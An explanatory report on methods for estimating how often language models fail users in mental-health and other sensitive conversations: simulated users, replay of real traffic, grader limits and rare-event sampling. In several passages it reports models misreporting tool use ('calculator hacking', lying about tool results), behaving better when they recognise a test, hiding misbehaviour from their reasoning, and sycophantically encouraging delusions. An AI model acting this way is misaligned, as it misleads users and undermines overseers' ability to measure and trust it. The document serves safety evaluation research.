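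Simulated users are much better for comparing how well two models handle the same situations. Transluce points out that this comparison is impossible in real use, where no two people have the same conversation. Comparing models on the same situations also gives more precise results from the same number of conversations.

One model might fail with 60 of 150 simulated users and another with 40 of 150, a difference of 13 percentage points. If each model talked to a different group of 150, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 3 to 24 points. If both talked to the same 150, and both failed with 32 of them, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 21 points, because some of the chance variation in how difficult the users are would affect both models equally. Separate groups would need nearly twice as many conversations to produce an interval this narrow.

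However, the conditions are equal only at the start. VERA-MH's simulated users can leave, so a cold model may lose a frustrated user after three messages while a warmer one keeps the conversation going for 30. The warmer model has ten times as many chances to make a mistake, and the user may also tell it about dangers they never mentioned to the cold one. Testers can limit this problem by reporting how long the conversations lasted and how many users disclosed a risk. Evaluation awareness could also make the comparison unfair, if one model recognises the test more often and behaves better because of it.

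Transluce released its transcripts, personas and scoring rules, so anyone can regrade the conversations, but developers can also train on them, which makes the test easier to beat. If a 2027 model does very well with the same 157 simulated users, testing it with new ones would show whether it had learned more than how to handle the original set.

Model rankings depend on what the tester values. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures, many unrelated to mental health. The models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they showed desirable behaviour, but by 38.6 points in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour. The rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure.

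In Mpathic's suicide test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. A company could report only the result that favoured its model and still describe the test accurately. Reporting each behaviour separately, with the number of conversations each result is based on, makes such selective reporting harder.

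## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A tester who invents users has to guess how many of them would state the danger plainly and how many would only hint at it. Real conversations already contain the right mix. A company can take a conversation that an older model handled, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They call it deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

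1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the live product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each type of failure and grade the replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast of the failure rate after release.
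5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

The last step is the method's main advantage because a frozen forecast can later be checked and found wrong. A score on a difficult prompt set doesn't predict a rate, so it can't be checked this way.

The sample excludes Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone in a suicidal crisis might well prefer a chat that leaves no history, so the sample may miss some of the conversations that matter most here.

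Each replay also covers only one reply. If the old model spent twenty messages agreeing with a delusion, the new model has to continue from there, even though it might have challenged the delusion at the second message. The new model can also start from a good conversation that it would have made worse. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

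### Three predictions about GPT-5.4

The strictest test concerned GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 types of failure. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, including bad replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The other nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned. They preregistered three predictions, meaning that they filed the predictions and the statistical tests before looking at the outcomes:

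- The replay would forecast failure rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had.
- It would also forecast them better than OpenAI's difficult prompts, in the nine content categories that had both. (The researchers converted scores on the prompts into rates by fitting earlier models' scores to their production rates.)
- No new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies.

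For the comparisons, each forecast received a penalty that grew as the observed count became more surprising. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader then flags *K* of *N* real replies, the penalty is

*−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N*

The researchers averaged the difference in penalties across nine categories. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The nine differences have 512 possible patterns of signs, and 24 of these favour the replay at least as strongly as the actual result. The p-value is therefore 24/512, or 0.047.

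The results changed as the researchers revised their work:

| Version | Replay against the previous model's rate | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but with outcomes unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected with outcomes known | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

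The only forecasts made before the release did not beat either alternative at the 5% significance level. In April, after making the replay more realistic, the researchers filed new forecasts, which clearly beat the difficult prompts. They then found a mistake in their calculation that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Because they had already seen the outcomes when they fixed it, they warn against calling the final p = 0.047 confirmatory. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the replay look better in the other comparison.

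Replaying real conversations did narrowly better than using difficult prompts, but it has not been shown to do better than assuming that nothing will change. That assumption is hard to beat when successive models behave alike, and many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's.

We also learn very little about mental health from the comparison with the previous model's rate. The penalty depends mostly on common failures, and fabricated facts moved the total about 700 times as much as self-harm did. The replay's forecast was far too low for fabricated facts (127 per 100,000, against an actual 322) but close for lying about tools (198 against 207, when GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65). A different result in either category could have changed the conclusion, regardless of how the model replied to suicidal users.

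The audit of real traffic found no new type of misaligned behaviour, in line with the third prediction. The threshold of 3 per 100,000 rests on the same reasoning as the rule of three, but it assumes the audit is certain to catch a behaviour only if it appears at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000. The evidence for this assumption is that, in hindsight, an audit of replayed conversations would have caught one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. That behaviour was fairly common, so it is a weak test of whether the audit would catch rare ones. The audit also looked only for misalignment, so it might miss a new way of failing someone in distress.

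### Which way the rates moved

In the best-known result, the replay correctly predicted whether a production rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them. The comparison covered three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the nine content categories tested with both methods.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the prompts therefore predicted no change. These misses fairly count against the prompts, because a test that no model fails can't detect a change. But without extremism, the replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. The results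 for all 27 are more relevant to a company deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change a lot.

None of the 13 large changes involved self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, because self-harm rates never changed by a factor of 1.5 and the other two categories weren't in the comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* includes a key point that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", without saying that this figure covers only large changes. The article also doesn't mention that the replay failed to beat the previous model's rate.

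### How large the errors were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so a method can score well just by recognising which failures are common.

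A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 is accurate enough for a company to know whether to expect ten bad replies or a thousand, but it is less useful for estimating a percentage reduction. Suppose a company forecasts that a failure rate will fall from 10 to 3.5 per 100,000, a 65% cut. If the 3.5 is off by a factor of 1.5, the true cut is either 48% or 77%. Half of the forecasts were off by more than that. With the same error, a forecast cut of 25% could turn out to be an increase of 13%.

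The table shows the three categories closest to OpenAI's October 2025 claim, along with calculator hacking, which had the largest error. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

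In all four rows, GPT-5.2's rate was closer to GPT-5.4's rate than the forecast was. Every forecast also got the direction of change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 wrong.

Chance could explain some of this. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the mental health forecast was not far above that limit. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, it was based on roughly six bad replies. With the sample sizes in the paper, the measured changes in mental health and self-harm could both be noise, but the rise in emotional reliance could not. That rate rose from about 25 bad replies in 200,000 to about 225 in 700,000, and the interval for the new rate runs from 1.7 to 3.9 times the old one.

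This rise matters because OpenAI's evidence before the release had suggested an improvement. Its system card for GPT-5.4, which used an early version of the replay, indicated a 41% cut in bad replies about emotional reliance. In tests with simulated users, whose scores OpenAI published later, GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 4.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 1.5%, a cut of 68%. In production, the rate rose by about 155%. The rise may have come from a change in the kinds of conversations users were having, with GPT-5.4 handling each kind as well as GPT-5.2 would have. But a company that had announced either of the expected reductions would have been claiming an improvement that its own traffic didn't show.

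### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay isn't realistic or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations.

Suppose that GPT-5.4 fails 4 times per 100,000 when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, 6 times when it replays its own, and a measured 12 times in production. The two replays use the same model and software, so the difference between 4 and 6 comes from the conversations, an error of a factor of 1.5. The second replay and production use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the difference between 6 and 12 comes from the replay's lack of realism, an error of a factor of 2. Together, the two errors make the forecast too low by a factor of 3. If the production rate had been 4, they would have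 cancelled out, and the forecast would have matched production despite both errors.

Lack of realism caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the replay was unrealistic mainly because it generated replies with different software from the live product's, a difference they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will talk about.

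However, conversations change over time. The researchers also tracked weekly failure rates and found that, in the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, but the largest changes were bigger between models. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly variation doesn't come only from users.

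For the rarest failures, much of the week-to-week variation is probably chance. The sample for GPT-5 contained about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a failure that occurs 5 times per 100,000 conversations would appear less than once a week on average, and its measured weekly rate would jump between zero and several times the true value.

If a failure rate often changes by a third from week to week with the same model, a one-third drop after a release is weak evidence that the release helped. A company can show that its drop is unusual by publishing the weekly rates for several months before and after the release.

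### Comparing two replays

A company can avoid some of these errors by replaying the same conversation openings with both the old and new models. They then respond to messages from the same users in the same week. If the replay's flaws distort both models' failure rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the relative reduction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses this approach. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 itself and GPT-5.6 Sol, and forecast that bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also checked how realistic the replay was by comparing GPT-5.5's replayed replies with its real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

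This is probably the best design any company has used for forecasting a reduction, but the 40% figure calls for some caution. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't correct for testing many categories. With ten categories and no real changes, one would pass on average. Only two content categories passed, one with the 40% reduction and the other with an increase in forbidden sexual content.

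The same card reports tests in which adversarial simulated users talked to the same two models about mental health. GPT-5.5 failed 18% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.9%, a 95% reduction. Replaying real conversations also showed an improvement, but the estimated reduction was less than 50%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the simulated users were designed to be difficult and GPT-5.6 Sol improved most on difficult conversations.

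The errors don't always cancel either. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the replays suggested that the rate of bad replies about self-harm would fall by about 80%, from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000. The production rate fell by 9%, from 5.5 to 5.0. Williams and colleagues correctly count this as a success in predicting the direction of change. The replayed rates probably represent about 14 and 2 bad replies, so chance may account for much of the gap between the predicted and actual reductions.

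OpenAI also left out the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the replay so much since publishing those forecasts that it could no longer compare them fairly with production traffic. It promised to prioritize this step in future cards, but GPT-5.4 remains the only model in this series with a published blind test. A company that wants to check its forecasts therefore has to keep the frozen version of its software and graders working until the outcomes are in, even if it has since built something better.

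### The same grader on both sides

Even a perfect match between forecast and outcome wouldn't establish the true failure rate, because the same grader produces both numbers.

Suppose that 5 replies in 100,000 are real failures, and that the grader catches all of them but also flags 10 acceptable replies. The forecast and the measured rate after release are then both 15 per 100,000, three times the true rate. If an update cuts real failures by 65%, the flags fall from 15 to 11.75. The company would forecast a 22% reduction and measure the same reduction in production.

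Agreement between the forecast and real traffic can also hide a false improvement. A grader that overlooks a new model's subtler failures will do so in both the replay and real traffic, so the forecast will match the measured failure rate even if the new model is no better.

The comparison tests everything except the grader: whether the sample was representative, whether the replay was realistic and whether the traffic stayed the same. Using one grader is the right way to test these, since two graders would introduce another source of disagreement. But the grader needs separate validation against human judgments.

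Williams and colleagues write that they reused graders OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they don't give error rates. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours. The rates in the paper are low enough that even a few false positives could change the results. A self-harm grader that wrongly flagged just 2 acceptable replies in 100,000 would account for more than half of GPT-5.4's measured rate of 3.7 per 100,000.

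The graders also labelled only the final reply for each type of failure, so they can't fully measure emotional reliance that builds up over weeks, either in the replay or in production.

### Whether models notice the test

Evaluation awareness could make a forecast too optimistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Replayed conversations should give fewer clues that they are tests, because real people wrote the user messages.

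The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave full conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which users don't normally see, for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also searched the reasoning for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model.

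| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The replay looks almost exactly like real use on the first measure, and on the other two the model was, if anything, less likely to mistake replayed conversations for tests than real ones. The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests mostly involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

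However, the conventional tests in this comparison were coding tasks, mathematics problems and staged opportunities to scheme or cheat. The copy recognised many of them from obvious features, such as exam-style questions. OpenAI's difficult prompts come from production traffic, and OpenAI notes that such tests don't have this problem. So the results are good evidence that models don't notice the replay, but not that the replay is less noticeable than the difficult prompts OpenAI uses for mental health. The comparison also didn't include conversations with simulated users.

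A replay is easier to recognise as a simulation when the model uses tools. A coding agent might issue hundreds of commands, and an unreleased model can't safely run them on live systems, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the results. In tests on internal coding tasks, a judge compared real and simulated continuations side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of that conversation, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

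In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73 (interval 30% to 69%).

OpenAI then excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, and the reduction was still about 57%, so voiced suspicion is unlikely to explain the improvement. This check can't rule out suspicion that the model never wrote down, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. If this trend continues, it will become harder to tell whether a good result reflects a safer model or one that is better at noticing tests.

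### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To see whether outsiders could use the method, its researchers repeated it with WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to have their conversations published.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is useful for detecting a large difference between models, but far too imprecise to verify that one has 65% fewer failures than another.

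Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 types of failure. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An outsider could therefore distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not failures whose rates are much closer together.

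WildChat's conversations are short and old. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The forecasts were worst for six failures connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The dataset has few conversations involving tools or longer tasks because people used chatbots differently in 2023.

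The same weakness probably applies to mental health failures that develop slowly. A two-message conversation can contain an explicit request for a suicide method, but it can't show a user's attachment growing over a month. People who know their conversation will be published may also avoid discussing their most private problems.

The small number of sensitive conversations is another limit. If about 0.05% of WildChat concerns self-harm, as Yu and colleagues estimated, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 50 relevant ones. A model that fails 10% of the time would fail in about 5 of them. Generating 20 replies to each opening would produce about 100 failures, but these would still come from only 50 situations, and the confidence interval would have to account for that.

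Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misaligned behaviour. Hiding it from the graders made the forecasts only slightly worse on average. In Sheahan and Carroll's tests, the typical error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Judging a reply to a suicidal user depends mainly on the reply itself, so the missing reasoning should matter less.

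The main advantage of a public dataset is that anyone can use it to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated test that Anthropic developed. The ranking of those models by flagged replies was almost identical to their Petri ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97).

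They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against a strong bias, but it doesn't show that either test measures rare, dangerous failures, because ordinary faults such as poor instruction-following could produce both rankings. No one has checked WildChat forecasts against the production traffic of Claude or Gemini, which only Anthropic and Google could do.

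### Continuing conversations that went wrong

In December 2025, Anthropic published a harder kind of replay. Newer models picked up real conversations partway through. The conversations were about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, and users had shared them through Claude's feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the conversation badly. A newer model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so to correct course it has to go against what appears to be its own earlier judgment.

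The older Opus 4.1 gave an appropriate reply in only 36% of these conversations, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73% and Opus 4.5 in 91%. Anthropic published two other suicide and self-harm tests of the same models, so the size of the improvement can be compared across methods:

| Test | Opus 4.1 fails | Opus 4.5 fails | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% | 50% |
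| Conversations of several turns | 44% | 14% | 68% |
| Continuing real conversations | 64% | 9% | 86% |

Opus 4.5 is better on every test, but its improvement could accurately be reported as either 86% or 50% fewer failures. Anthropic explains that continuing old conversations measures whether a model can recover from a worse model's mistakes, not how likely it is to respond well from the start. Anthropic ran all three tests without Claude's usual system prompt and gave no sample sizes.

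Unlike OpenAI's random sample, these conversations come from people who chose to press a button, and Anthropic selected them by topic, so they can't provide a failure rate for all traffic. But the set contains many more sensitive conversations than a random sample of the same size would, so it is better suited to measuring the conditional failure rate, at least for recovery.

Anthropic used the same technique to test for sycophancy, and the models did much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in simulated conversations, all three had scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

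Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations, not just ones in which Claude had behaved badly, so some may have contained little to correct. Opus 4.5's 10% score therefore doesn't mean that it failed in the other 90%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back. It found that this could feel excessive to users, and had deliberately reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

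## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its replay to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. But in a service that handles a billion messages a week, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages still happens about 100 times each week.

Some failures are rare because few people send the message that causes them. For example, a model might always misread a slang term for suicide that hardly anyone uses. Other failures are rare because the model seldom gives the harmful reply, even when the message is common. A model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, partly at random, so it can answer the same ordinary message well 9,999 times and dangerously the next time. Testing more messages helps to find the first kind of failure, but finding the second kind requires sampling many replies to the same message.

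### Unusual replies to an ordinary message

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. An automated judge labelled the replies, and its mistakes could account for some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 acceptable reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

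Drawing 10,000 replies to every message is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Each failure counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

*estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum over the failures of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)*

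Here k is the number of replies drawn, including acceptable ones. Suppose a message has only two possible bad replies, and someone draws 500 replies from the altered model.

| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Typical count in 500 | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the user is a burden | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Describes a suicide method | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
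| Anything acceptable | 0.9999 | 0.7 | – | 350 | 0 |

Dividing the total of 0.05 by 500 gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.14 in 10,000. An estimate this precise would take about 1.9 million replies from the original model, and a sample of 500 of its replies would contain no failures 95% of the time.

The example works well because the altered model makes both failures much more likely, by roughly similar factors. Suppose the original model writes a third bad reply 3 times in 10,000, but the altered model writes it only once in 100,000. The true failure probability is now 4 in 10,000. The third reply will be absent from 99.5% of samples of 500 draws, and the estimate will then still be about 1 in 10,000, with the same narrow interval. If the reply does appear, its weight is 30 and the estimate jumps to 6%, which is 150 times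 too high. Stratified samples of traffic have the same weakness when a filter misses some failures.

Long replies make the weights harder to control, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times more likely.

Angell and colleagues therefore tried to keep the altered model close to the original. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, took the average difference as a "refusal direction", and partly removed that direction from the activity while the model wrote. They also mixed the altered model's predictions with the original's, and could let the original finish the reply after a set number of tokens. They chose the settings through a search over a tenth of the requests.

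The researchers checked importance sampling by comparing its estimates from 1,000 altered replies per request with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones, and most agreed closely. Across their tests, importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and they report that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But at that rate, 10,000 ordinary replies contain no failure 37% of the time, and the comparison excluded every request with a count of zero. The comparison is therefore good evidence for failures of around 1 in 1,000 and much weaker evidence for rarer ones. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting.

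Importance sampling doesn't correct for the judge's false alarms either, and for very rare failures these can easily outnumber the real ones.

### A check against a billion replies

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of altered models by researchers at Transluce. They first generated 50 million short replies to each of 20 real prompts with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. With that many replies, they could reliably measure how often simple behaviours occurred, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, including some as rare as 1 in 100,000. They then used various altered models to estimate the same probabilities from 960 replies each.

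The methods that needed less compute were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. The most accurate method was wrong by a factor of about four. It trained the model on real examples of each behaviour, and finding them took millions of ordinary replies. Those replies contained a median of 1,221 examples per task, enough to estimate the probability to within about 6% by counting them.

When an altered model needed more than 960 replies for an accurate estimate, it mostly underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous kind of error. Steering, the technique that Angell and colleagues used, always made swearing common enough to study but never did so for mentions of ChatGPT or goblins, so a company can't assume that an altered model that works for one type of failure will work for another.

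One of the harder tests, directly relevant to mental health, used a question about how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. The small model told the user to kill themselves in about one in 4,500 replies, according to a language-model judge. Every method reproduced these failures less faithfully than it did the simple behaviours. Even an explicit instruction to encourage suicide never produced the behaviour in at least a tenth of the replies, the minimum the benchmark required.

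Newer methods may do better. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's parameters to make a chosen failure more likely, while limiting how unstable the importance weights become. The team checked its estimates for more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, against independent reference probabilities. In one set of tests, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But the models were tiny by current standards, and 95% of estimates for events that rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

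Other methods don't require building an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) lets the original model write but repeatedly shifts sampling effort to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in failure. Dorman and colleagues repeatedly cut off a reply and regenerate its ending, using a rule that favours unusual results, and then reweight the results. They tested this by estimating how often a model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found none.

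### Unusual messages

Even a perfect estimate of how often one message gets a harmful reply reveals little about the rate across all traffic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. A company therefore needs to know how the probability varies across all the messages people send, including those too unusual to appear in its sample.

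Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst messages in a small sample. They estimate each message's failure probability *p*, convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. If *S* is the share of messages that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

*ln S = aψ + b*

They fit this straight line to the ten scores and extend it to messages rarer than any in the sample.

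On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same factor. Suppose 1 message in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast is that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Rarity of the message | Failure probability | |
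|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 topics about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Their forecasts were more accurate for the share of requests whose failure probability exceeds a given threshold, which is closer to a prevalence. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6.

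Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which a developer can calculate without sampling any replies. Calculating the probability that a reply subtly encourages a delusion is much harder, because such encouragement could take countless forms.

The method assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as future traffic and that the straight line continues beyond the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, defining risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

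A rare type of message, such as one written in the private code that an Ash user invented, can cause this kind of error. If 1 message in 50,000 used such a code and the model always missed the danger, a sample of 1,000 messages would have a 98% chance of containing no coded messages. The fitted line would then describe only the risk from uncoded messages.

Schwarzer and Niekum also show that part of the error depends on how each model's highest risk scores are spread out. When an old and a new model are compared, their errors may therefore not cancel, and the new model could look safer just because the line fits it differently. They address this by training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

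### Working up to the rarest cases

Jones and colleagues' method requires a failure probability for each message. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method, RareTrap, that requires only the replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. The tester sends a batch of random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe results, generates similar prompts from those, and repeats until enough replies cross the chosen severity threshold.

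For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the event was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the prompts produced at least 878 tokens. Among new prompts that also passed that mark, a tenth reached 1,719, and among those that passed 1,719, a tenth reached 8,118. About a third of the last group reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335*

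or about 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced only about one such reply.

In each of four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval. The paper doesn't claim accuracy for much rarer events. The method also needs a severity scale with intermediate steps, as length has. For suicide conversations, a judge would have to distinguish a slightly bad reply from a worse one reliably enough to guide the search.

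The main limitation is the prompts, which are 40-token strings generated from random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model. Replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The paper states that its results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Why finding a failure doesn't give its probability

Companies also look for rare failures by red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that automated attacks test whether someone can break a model, not how likely realistic users are to do so. For example, a search counts as successful if it finds a message that gets the model to provide a suicide method every time. That is an emergency if one user in a thousand writes something similar, but it adds almost nothing to the failure rate if the message is a string of symbols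 that nobody would type.

The share of a red team's attempts that succeed isn't a failure rate, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. If the team finds 100 failing prompts for an old model and 20 for a new one, the new model might fail less often, or its failures might be harder for that team to find. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also miss common failures by looking in the wrong place.

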